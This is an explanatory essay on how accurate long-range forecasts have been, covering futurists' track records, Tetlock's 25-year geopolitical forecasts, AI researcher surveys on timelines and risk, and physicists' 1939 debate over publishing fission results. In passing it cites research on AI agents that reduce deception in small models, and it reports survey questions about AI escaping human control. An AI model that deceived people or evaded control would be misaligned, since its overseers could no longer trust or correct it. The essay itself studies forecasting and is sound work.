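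Arb collected about a third of the nonfiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein and graded hundreds of predictions as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). It also rated how difficult each prediction had been, from things already generally known to things that no trend pointed to. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) gives hit rates for predictions at least 30 years ahead of about half for Asimov and Clarke and about 35 percent for Heinlein. Some of Heinlein's successes were easy, such as his prediction that nobody would invent time travel. Arb's work is reported in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022), which concluded that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

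Dan Luu, a programmer who writes about technology, came to the opposite view a few months later in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. He chose futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones and found that every one had a poor record. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose admirers credit him with 86 percent accuracy, got 4 of 59 predictions right, or 7 percent. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3 percent right and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10 percent. Many of the others made predictions too vague to score.

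Karnofsky and Luu disagree partly because they treat near misses differently. Suppose a writer makes 100 predictions, and graders mark 40 as right, 40 as wrong, 15 as near misses and 5 as ambiguous. Karnofsky leaves out the near misses and the ambiguous predictions, and gets 40 out of 80, or 50 percent. Luu counts near misses as wrong and leaves out only the ambiguous predictions, and gets 40 out of 95, or 42 percent.

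Arb and Luu also disagree about what counts as a prediction. One statement said that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well" be used to the full, and Arb marked it as right. Luu would not have scored it, since nothing could have proved it wrong. Removing ten such statements from the 40 successes in the example would lower the hit rate to 30 out of 85, or 35 percent. Luu would also have marked some of Arb's other successes as wrong because he reads predictions more literally.

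How graders' ratings are combined can matter even more. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to rate 105 predictions that Kurzweil had made about 2019. Karnofsky used the share of all ratings that were "true", which was about 12 percent. Luu instead averaged the ratings for each prediction, and only three of the 105, or 3 percent, came out as "true". If one volunteer in four rated a prediction "true", that rating counts toward the 12 percent, but the prediction doesn't count toward the 3 percent. Luu has a good reason not to pool the ratings, because the volunteers chose which predictions to skip. But his method is strict, since a prediction needs almost unanimous support to average out as "true".

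Even graders using the same rules often disagree. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had language models grade one of Asimov's articles on nearly the same scale as Arb, and their marks agreed with Arb's on seven of the ten predictions that could be matched. Readers of Karnofsky's post also objected to some marks. In 1949, Heinlein predicted that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb marked this as wrong, although people were in orbit by 1961.

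The two men disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Luu accepts that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein still did much better than his futurists after he had corrected for near misses, so part of the disagreement comes from their having assessed different people. Strict scoring is right for someone who plans to act on a particular prediction, but a near miss is some evidence for someone who wants to know whether long-range thinking tends to point in the right direction. Neither man had a baseline, so neither could show how well an ordinary educated person would have done.

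Luu also looked at people who had predicted well. Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s foresaw in some detail how the web browser would become more important than the operating system, and the programmer Steve Yegge got about half of his nine predictions right, mostly at a range of five to ten years. Luu thinks they succeeded because they knew their subjects deeply and studied their own mistakes, while the futurists applied one or two big ideas to everything. This is only weak evidence that researchers can forecast well in their own fields, because Luu picked these people from memory, already knowing they had done well. A fair test would require choosing the experts first and then waiting to see whether their predictions came true.

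### How does a Brier score work?

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has run the closest thing to a test of forecasts this far ahead. Most questions in his best-known tournaments, which identified unusually accurate "superforecasters", covered only one to six months, but in 1988 and 1997 he had also asked some specialists to make forecasts 25 years ahead. The last of these came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024).

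They used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (f − x)²

A forecast can be scored as (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose that in 1997 a forecaster gave Pakistan a 70 percent chance of declaring itself a nuclear power within 25 years, and Iran a 20 percent chance. Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, so the Pakistan forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Iran had not declared itself a nuclear power by 2022, so the Iran forecast scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. The forecaster's average score is 0.065, compared with 0.25 for someone who answers 50 percent to every question.

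Brier scores, where lower is better, look good when events are rare, so they should be compared with a baseline. If 12 percent of the countries on a list acquire nuclear weapons, a forecaster who gives every country a zero chance scores 0.12 without knowing anything about them. A forecaster who gives every country the base rate of 12 percent scores slightly better, at about 0.11.

That second person is also perfectly calibrated, meaning that events given a 12 percent chance happen 12 percent of the time. But the forecasts are useless for deciding which country to worry about. A good forecaster has to be well calibrated and also give higher probabilities to events that will happen than to those that won't.

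### What happened to the 25-year forecasts?

Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 to estimate the chance that each of about 20 countries would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons, backed by a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock counted people as experts if they said they had worked on the subject, which gave him 15 experts on nuclear weapons across the two years and nine on borders. The rest were well-educated specialists in other fields.

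Over all three periods, the nuclear experts had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for non-experts. On borders, the experts scored 0.097 and the non-experts 0.092, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

| Years ahead | Nuclear: base rate | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: non-experts | Borders: base rate | Borders: experts | Borders: non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
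| 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base-rate columns show a baseline score, calculated by using the true frequency for that period as the forecast probability for every case. Nobody could have known those frequencies in advance, so beating the baseline is an achievement. At 25 years, the nuclear experts still had half the baseline's error. Forecasters of border changes had about a third less error than the baseline at five years, but only about an eighth less at 25.

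Forecasting error grew about 2.5 times as fast over time for borders as for nuclear weapons. This was partly because borders changed more often, in 9 of the 40 cases over 25 years, so forecasters had more changes to predict. But they also found it harder to tell which borders would change than which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. Experts had given the borders that changed within 25 years an average 37 percent chance of changing. Nuclear experts had given the countries that acquired weapons an average 72 percent chance of doing so, compared with 52 percent from non-experts.

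Experts and non-experts were about equally well calibrated on nuclear weapons. The experts did better because they could distinguish between countries, rather than because they rated every country as a high risk. When experts put a country's chance above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for non-experts. One expert wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring and that North Korea was five to ten years away. North Korea's first test came nine years later.

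Tetlock and colleagues think most of this success comes from considering a few questions: whether the country has an active weapons program, whether it believes its survival is at risk, and whether an alliance could reassure it or sanctions could stop it. The engineering needed to build a bomb is also well understood, whereas political scientists know much less about why borders change.

Many of the forecasters also underestimated how risk builds up. An event with a 10 percent chance of happening in each five-year period has a 41 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of happening at least once in 25 years. Most people who gave a chance of at least 10 percent for the first five years gave too low a chance for the longer periods, although the nuclear experts came closest to the correct arithmetic. Researchers could easily underestimate how a small yearly chance that somebody will misuse their work builds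 up in the same way.

The study is small, and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge its weaknesses. Their measure of expertise was crude, and participants spent about a minute on each country. Participants could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, so they had to round a 3 percent chance down to zero, and 65 percent of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right, and the period turned out to be fairly calm.

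The nuclear result also rests on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and Pakistan and North Korea count twice because both groups judged them. The experts' advantage is statistically significant when the 126 combinations of country and period count as separate cases, but those cases are far from independent. The study is good evidence that skilled forecasting 25 years ahead is possible, but it provides little information about how common such skill is.

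### Which questions stayed predictable?

Forecasters were most accurate about slow changes with well-understood causes, and about whether a technology would be possible at all. Experts could follow a weapons program for decades because it needs particular materials and a government that wants it. Albright's judges rated about 80 percent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communications as correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. The cost of computing had been falling for years by 1967 and continued to fall, while the forecast of human hibernation had no comparable trend to support it.

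Extrapolating a trend is much less reliable when forecasters don't ask what is causing it. Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year, and that people could then expect to live indefinitely. Luu points out that worldwide life expectancy was rising by about 0.3 years a year at the time of the prediction, mostly because poorer countries were catching up, and that it was rising more slowly among people who already lived long lives.

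Dates were harder to predict. Fye's 14 percent is the clearest evidence, and Scientific American, looking back at Asimov's 1964 predictions, concludes that almost every new technology takes longer to arrive than science-fiction writers imagine. However, Kott and Perconti mention one forecasting project that reported average errors of only one to three years on ten-year forecasts, although it apparently relied on experts' opinions to decide when a technology had become widespread.

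Forecasters also had trouble predicting what people would do with a technology. Dixon was roughly right that telephone lines would become much cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them. People bought mobile phones instead. Asimov expected large solar power stations in deserts and a worldwide campaign for birth control. Scientific American attributes misses like these to a lack of political will rather than to the technology. No study here has compared the accuracy of forecasts about feasibility, timing and use with the same forecasters and scoring rules, so it is uncertain how much their accuracy differs.

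### How close is this to "what will my paper lead to?"

A researcher's question is harder than any of these, partly because the researcher has to think of the possible outcomes first, and the important one may not occur to anyone. Tetlock's forecasters received a list of countries and possible border changes that somebody had already chosen as plausible. Someone listing the possible consequences of the 1986 paper on backpropagation would have had to think of programs that hold a conversation.

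None of these forecasts was about a counterfactual effect either. The writers whose forecasts Kott and Perconti assessed predicted that a type of weapon would exist, and did not have to say whose research it would depend on.

Researchers predicting the long-run effects of their work are probably most like a foundation predicting the results of its grants. Muehlhauser writes that most of Open Philanthropy's forecasts are imprecise, because the things that matter most to a grant are very hard or impossible to define exactly. Staff also write the forecasts quickly and rarely have a clear base rate. He thinks these differences from Tetlock's experts, taken alone, suggest that the staff's forecasts are less accurate. Most researchers would have the same problems, and wanting their work to turn out well would make accurate prediction harder still.

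Technical feasibility is easier to forecast than social use. For example, researchers can use the long trend in computing costs to estimate whether a phone will be able to run a certain kind of model by 2040. The record of past forecasts gives them much less reason to trust a prediction about whether police forces will use that model to identify protesters. Muehlhauser describes one way to make even a vague forecast checkable: name a panel in advance and predict how its members will rule. This is expensive, and the panel has to be willing to do the job decades later.

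A good forecasting record is also weak evidence of skill at predicting rare disasters. In 1997 Tetlock's nuclear experts gave a 5 percent chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the other participants gave 13 percent. No one did, so the experts scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out in that decade, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 over the 10- and 25-year forecasts. The Brier score also penalizes such errors fairly lightly. If a disaster happens, somebody who gave it a 1 percent chance scores 0.98, and somebody who gave it 10 percent scores 0.81. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for catastrophic risks, which would make the first person's penalty twice the second's.

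## What do AI researchers expect, and how have their forecasts fared?

AI researchers know their subject far better than most futurists did, and since 2016 survey teams have repeatedly asked them for dates and probabilities for what AI will do. Some of those dates have passed, and AI has reached several other milestones decades before the researchers expected. Their answers also vary greatly with the wording of the question, so it is hard to say exactly what they believe.

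### Two dates for the same event

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the largest of these forecasting surveys in October 2023. It offered $50 to take part to everyone it could reach who had published the year before at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and 2,778 people replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports their answers.

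In the survey's questions about full automation, some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. Others estimated the same for every occupation, and their combined answers reached 50 percent only in 2116.

These dates were 69 years apart, and the gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The dates ought to be close together, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and a machine that can do every task a surgeon does can do a surgeon's job. For both questions, respondents were also told to consider only what would be feasible and to ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

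Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers about tasks and occupations differ. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations had first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers could be automated, and had named a job they thought would be among the last. Thinking about particular jobs may have made them more cautious.

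The forecasts for single milestones are also inconsistent. According to VentureBeat, respondents expected AI to be able to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 27 years, or around 2050. That is three years later than the forecast for machines surpassing people at every task, including mathematics. Different people answered each question, so perhaps nobody contradicted themselves, but the combined answers are contradictory if read as the view of the field.

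### How much depends on the question?

A smaller change of wording had a large effect too. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within a fixed number of years, such as 10, 20 and 40. People with settled beliefs should give matching answers either way. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the raw answers on the automation of all tasks. The median answer for a 50 percent chance was 20 years among people who gave years, but the median chance within 20 years was only 30 percent among people who gave probabilities.

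AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The average curve crosses 50 percent in 2047. Adamczewski pooled the questions about tasks and occupations, used the median curve instead of the average, and got 2073 from the same survey. He is only moderately confident that pooling the questions is an improvement, and has very little confidence that the median is better than the average. Still, his result shows that a reasonable analyst could have reported a date 26 years later.

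The respondents also disagreed widely, which a single date doesn't show. In Adamczewski's analysis, a quarter of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1 percent and another quarter put it above 60 percent, so at least one of these groups must be badly wrong.

In the summer of 2022, the same question about tasks had produced a date of 2060, so the forecast moved 13 years closer in about fourteen months, after moving only one year in the six years before that. AI Impacts invited authors from more conferences in 2023, but this doesn't explain the change, because those who had published at the two original conferences gave very similar answers to everyone else.

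ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and people should change their forecasts when something surprises them, so a 13-year shift is not in itself a sign of bad judgment. But it does mean the 2022 forecast was a weak basis for planning. A researcher who trusted it would have chosen projects for a world with human-level machines 37 years away, and a year later would have had to plan for 24. The forecast dates for occupations look even less stable. They became 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier by 2023, though the 2016 figure came from only about 100 people and the 2022 figure from about 200.

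The wording of the question affected researchers' forecasts more than ChatGPT did. In 2023, those asked for a year expected machines to surpass humans at every task 17 years sooner than those asked for a probability.

### Which milestones has AI reached?

The surveys also asked about specific tasks, and these forecasts are easier to check. Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 survey's forecasts for 32 tasks six and a half years after researchers made them. The researchers were about right on the overall pace. They had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible by then, and he judged that AI had done ten. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.21. It would have been 0.27 if they had expected every task to take 50% longer, and 0.29 if they had expected every task to take two-thirds of the time.

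The researchers were less good at predicting which tasks AI would do first. They had some idea of the order, because their score worsened from about 0.21 to 0.31 when Levermore randomly shuffled the dates among the tasks. But giving every task the same 31 percent chance, which turned out to be the base rate, would also have scored about 0.21. Nobody could have known that rate in 2016, though, and Levermore's rounding of the probabilities made the researchers' score slightly worse than it should have been. He also had to judge for himself which tasks AI had done. He thought AI had moved faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

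The forecasts for mathematics have done much worse since then. The 2016 dates here come from Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*.

| Task | Even chance, 2016 survey | Even chance, 2023 survey | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a website that takes payments, from a specification | not asked | by 2028 | reached |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | by 2033 | almost certainly reached |
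| Routinely find and prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2066 | about 2045 | reached for proofs, less clear for finding them |
| Solve a famous open problem without human help | not asked | about 2050 | reached |

Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the ability to build a payment website arrived on time or early. In July 2026, AFP reported that AI systems from two Chinese companies had scored 100 percent at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The Putnam is a contest for undergraduates, but by then AI was also doing research mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results.

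On December 2, 2026, Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's internal models found the argument and the company's researchers confirmed it. The 2023 respondents had expected an achievement of this kind 24 years later.

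A milestone given a 50 percent chance of arriving by a certain date could easily arrive much earlier, and the mathematical milestones are closely related, so the forecasts for them are not separate failures. The respondents also got the order wrong. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a famous problem. That 20-year lead is no longer possible, whether or not AI can yet write a novel good enough for the bestseller list.

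Other milestones are harder to judge. In 2023, respondents thought it would take more than ten years before AI could run a machine-learning study and write it up well enough for a leading conference. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes AI agents that reduced problems such as deception in small models, with methods that beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers. But when the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, according to its report, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026).

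Machines therefore still fall short of people at some tasks, and the forecast of 2047 could turn out to be right. The mathematical results show that respondents badly underestimated progress in mathematics, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the 2047 forecast is wrong.

### Do experts on AI forecast it better than other people?

A tournament in 2022 allowed a direct comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were superforecasters. They made forecasts on 172 questions and tried to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the institute published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

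Four of those questions were about how well AI would do on difficult tests. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
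| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts and superforecasters both expected slower AI progress than occurred, but the experts were less surprised. They may have understood the technology better, or they may have been more optimistic about technology in general. Experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters on the climate questions, where optimism made their forecasts less accurate. They expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture almost twice as much carbon dioxide from the air as superforecasters did, and both estimates were at least 30 times too high. We can't tell from the tournament which explanation is right for AI, because there were few questions and the AI and climate experts were different people.

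Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. However, individuals in neither group beat the two simple rules of assuming no change and extending the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median forecast of the whole group was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the extended trend.

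A researcher judging a project can extend a trend in a few minutes, or spend an afternoon asking several colleagues for a number and taking the median. Either method is likely to be more accurate than the researcher's own best guess, at least over two or three years and on questions with numerical answers.

The tournament was also meant to test whether short-run accuracy shows whose long-run forecasts to trust. The institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero. Superforecasters and experts disagreed widely about the long run, and accuracy on the 2025 questions does not show which of them to trust. Grace and colleagues report that the median superforecaster in the tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent,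 while the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. More of the questions come due in 2030, including one about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI as capable as people in all areas, exists by then. Superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

### A panel that answers every month

In 2025 the institute began asking a fixed panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy for new forecasts each month. A fixed panel avoids a problem with the AI Impacts surveys, where answers might change because different people responded. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), the median member expected AI to assist in 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time, and expected 15 percent of American adults to use AI for companionship every day.

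The panel's median member gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and only one had been solved by 2025. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled another, the Riemann hypothesis. The panel was right that this would probably happen, but it happened in roughly the first of the 15 years. A 60 percent chance spread evenly over that period gives each year a chance of about 6 percent, since 1 − 0.4^(1/15) ≈ 0.06.

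*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticizes the wording of the panel's questions, citing an earlier survey by the same institute. When that survey asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5 percent. It asked others for a "1 in X" chance, after giving them examples of unlikely events such as death by lightning. Their median answer was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

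If AI researchers are equally sensitive, their answers about extinction mean very little. AI Impacts gives reasons to doubt that they are in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods. As far as it knows, the effect has appeared only once. Also, someone who believed the chance was one in millions but felt they had to give a whole number would probably write 0 or 1 percent, not 5. Many researchers gave 10 percent or more, and it seems unlikely that they all meant something tiny. These are good arguments against an error of 750,000 times, but they do not rule out an error of five or ten times.

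### Do researchers expect AI to do good or harm?

AI Impacts asked its respondents to suppose that machines would one day surpass people at every task, and to assign probabilities to five kinds of long-run outcome for humanity. Most (68 percent) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 58 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Many respondents were in both groups. They were also divided on which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most hopeful, with 35 percent choosing a slower pace and 38 percent a faster one.

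The survey asked about extinction more directly in three versions of a question, which AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) prints in full. One version asked for the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5 percent. Another asked for the chance that this would happen because people were unable to control AI, and the median was 10 percent. The two medians can't both be right, because a disaster from one cause can't be more likely than the same disaster from any cause. The second version probably drew higher estimates because mentioning loss of control made the disaster easier to imagine. The answers are therefore better evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously than of how large they think it is.

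A team at University College London (UCL) thinks asking researchers for such numbers is a mistake. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analyzed replies, collected in the summer of 2024, from 4,260 people who had posted papers on AI between 2020 and early 2024. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for a probability, and sorted the 3,718 answers into about 50 categories.

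The most common worries were malicious use, at 11 percent, and misuse, at 10 percent, followed by misinformation and the loss of jobs. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Only about 3 percent named existential risk, meaning a catastrophe that humanity could not recover from, and another 4 percent worried about keeping AI under human control. Most respondents were positive about AI overall, and only 9 percent thought its risks outweighed its benefits.

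The two surveys don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. A person can believe that AI has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The AI Impacts respondents also rated misinformation as the greatest concern when given a list, with 86 percent calling it substantial or extreme. The UCL answers show which concerns come to mind first, but not how likely researchers think a catastrophe is.

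### Should anyone ask researchers for forecasts?

O'Donovan and colleagues object that the AI Impacts survey treated researchers as having "privileged access to relevant knowledge" about the future, when their knowledge is of existing AI. They argue that asking for probabilities hides the variety and uncertainty of researchers' opinions and leaves no room for people who see the risks differently. They also think AI Impacts' focus on existential risk influenced its questions.

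The evidence on wording supports part of this objection, since forecasts that shift by 17 years with the form of the question reflect little knowledge. But the claim that the forecasts hide uncertainty is only partly fair. Each person in the AI Impacts survey gave three probabilities for a milestone, which show how unsure they were, and the published data include the spread between people. Headlines that report only "2047" do hide the uncertainty, so Adamczewski recommends giving a range of dates.

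AI Impacts accepts that the forecasts are inconsistent and unreliable, and lists this first among the survey's weaknesses. It replies that nobody can avoid guessing, since a government deciding whether to regulate a technology already relies on a guess about how that technology will turn out. It argues that the guesses of thousands of informed people may be better than the unstated guesses of a few officials. It adds that many people used to assume that nobody who worked on AI was worried about extinction, and that even rough numbers were enough to show this was false.

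The two groups also disagree about whose sample is better. AI Impacts got replies from 15 percent of the people it reached, and puts the UCL survey's response rate at 4 percent. The UCL team reports 7.6 percent because it counted everyone who started the survey. Counting only the people whose answers it analyzed gives roughly 4 percent.

One reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that the people who ignored the survey held different views from those who answered, which would skew the results, because researchers who are not concerned about AI may not have opened it. To guard against this, AI Impacts mentioned only "the future of AI progress" in its invitation. Of the people who began the survey, 95 percent finished, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. AI Impacts also looked separately at people who had hardly ever thought about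 the social effects of very advanced AI, since they had little reason to take part out of concern. Their median answer on extinction was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents. It is therefore unlikely that a worried minority produced the result.

The UCL team did not pay respondents, and it expects that people interested in its questions were more likely to reply. It invited a much wider group than AI Impacts did, including social scientists who study AI and people who use it in other sciences, so its respondents were on average less involved in building advanced models. About 77 percent worked in universities or research organizations. People in industry were also less likely to reply to AI Impacts, and their share of those who replied was 61 percent of their share of those who did not. Both teams found people through their publications, so they missed the many company researchers who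 no longer publish. Both surveys are more than two years old and predate the results of 2026.

### Are the people closest to a technology less sure of it?

The UCL team based its expectations on a theory from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied the engineers who built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and compared their confidence in the missiles' accuracy with other people's. The engineers had doubts because they knew how many assumptions lay behind each figure. Officials and officers who relied on the missiles but had not built them were much more confident. People further away, who distrusted the program or favored a rival weapon, also had doubts. MacKenzie called the dip in doubt among the middle group the "certainty trough".

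If AI follows the same pattern, the most confident predictions will come from people who are close to the research but not doing it, such as investors, executives and commentators. Researchers would then do better to treat their own doubts as evidence than to defer to someone who sounds more certain.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their results support MacKenzie's theory. The variety of worries they found is consistent with it but is weak evidence, because they did not survey investors or executives as a separate group, and researchers can have different worries without each of them being in doubt. On one policy question, about which text and images companies may use to train models, 5 percent of researchers answered "don't know", compared with 25 percent of the British public in another survey. This does not refute the theory, which also allows for doubt among outsiders.

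The forecasting tournament fits the theory slightly better. The superforecasters, who mostly did not work on AI, were surer than the experts that AI would not win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and they were wrong. But superforecasters have learned to expect little change, which is usually a good rule, and that may explain their confidence without MacKenzie's theory.

### Who do researchers think is responsible?

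Two thirds of the UCL respondents agreed that the creators of AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world impacts. This surprised the team, because scientists have often left responsibility to the people who use their work.

The researchers' worries suggest a less settled view of who is responsible. They most often mentioned what other people would do with AI, and less often faults in the technology itself or in the companies that develop it. The UCL team sees some signs of a "division of moral labour" in which scientists answer for the research and society answers for its uses. The statement that "the people who create AI systems" are responsible was also ambiguous. A university researcher who agrees with it may be thinking of OpenAI or Google, and not of someone who published a training method those companies later used.

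Believing that AGI is inevitable may further weaken researchers' sense of responsibility. Hinton's excuse, that someone else would have done the work if he hadn't, relies on similar reasoning. About half of the respondents thought AGI was inevitable, and they were much more likely than the others to say AI should be developed as quickly as possible. The survey can't show whether this belief leads people to favor speed or whether people who already favor speed find the belief convenient.

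In 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that a strong majority wanted institutions to review work for possible harms before publication. Most also opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but fewer objected to other military projects, such as logistics.

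Researchers who agree that a problem matters do not always think they should work on it. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers about the danger that an advanced AI system would pursue exactly the goal people gave it and not what they wanted. Fifty-four percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Only 31 percent thought it was more valuable to work on than other problems in AI, and 30 percent thought it was less valuable. Some may have judged that it was too early to make progress. If they based that judgment on the dates they forecast in the same survey, the mathematical results of 2026 are a reason to reconsider it.

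## What did physicists and biologists foresee when they decided about dangerous research?

Physicists and biologists had to make decisions about work that might prove dangerous before AI researchers did. In 1939 physicists realized that splitting uranium atoms could lead to a bomb, and since the 1970s biologists have had to decide several times whether to do, publish or abandon experiments that worried them. Much of this was dual-use research, research done for a legitimate purpose whose results somebody could also use to cause serious harm. Some of these scientists left letters, proposals and committee records from before the outcome, so historians can compare what the scientists expected with what happened.

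### Szilard's chain reaction

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, worried about nuclear weapons before anyone knew how to make one. He had fled to England when Hitler took power, and in 1933 he thought of a chain reaction. If one neutron (a particle in the nucleus) hit an atom and knocked out two more, those two could hit other atoms, and the reaction would grow until it released a huge amount of energy. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, warning of explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret* that Britain's leading physicists found secrecy alien to science, suspected that Szilard wanted to make money from the patent, and thought his chain reaction would not work.

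Those who doubted Szilard were right that the version he had in mind would not work. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told Katja Grace that Szilard's patent assumed a nuclear process nobody had observed. Szilard did not guess that atoms would split, and he planned to begin his search with iridium, 15 places away from uranium in the periodic table. Wellerstein sees no good reason why anyone in 1934 should have thought the idea workable. He says it looks visionary today only to people who ignore everything Szilard got wrong.

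Scientists in Germany and Scandinavia discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, at the end of 1938. Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions for five years and saw the danger as soon as he heard the news. But he was now only slightly ahead of other physicists. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each realized within about a week that fission might allow a chain reaction.

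### Why didn't the physicists keep quiet?

Szilard urged Fermi to keep work on fission secret. Although Fermi had just fled Fascist Italy, he answered "Nuts!" because he thought uranium probably would not release enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Szilard later recalled that they had both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

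Fermi and Szilard disagreed about more than the odds of a bomb. Germany might get a bomb first if Fermi was wrong, while a mistake by Szilard would only delay a few papers. So even a small chance of a bomb could justify withholding the papers, if that had some chance of working.

By mid-March 1939 both men's experiments had shown that uranium releases neutrons when it splits, probably about two each time. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. He disliked the idea but accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to wait.

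Szilard and his friends soon had a workable plan. Physicists would send papers to journals to prove who had made a discovery first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, and so did a rival group in Washington. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, agreed to the plan, although he doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

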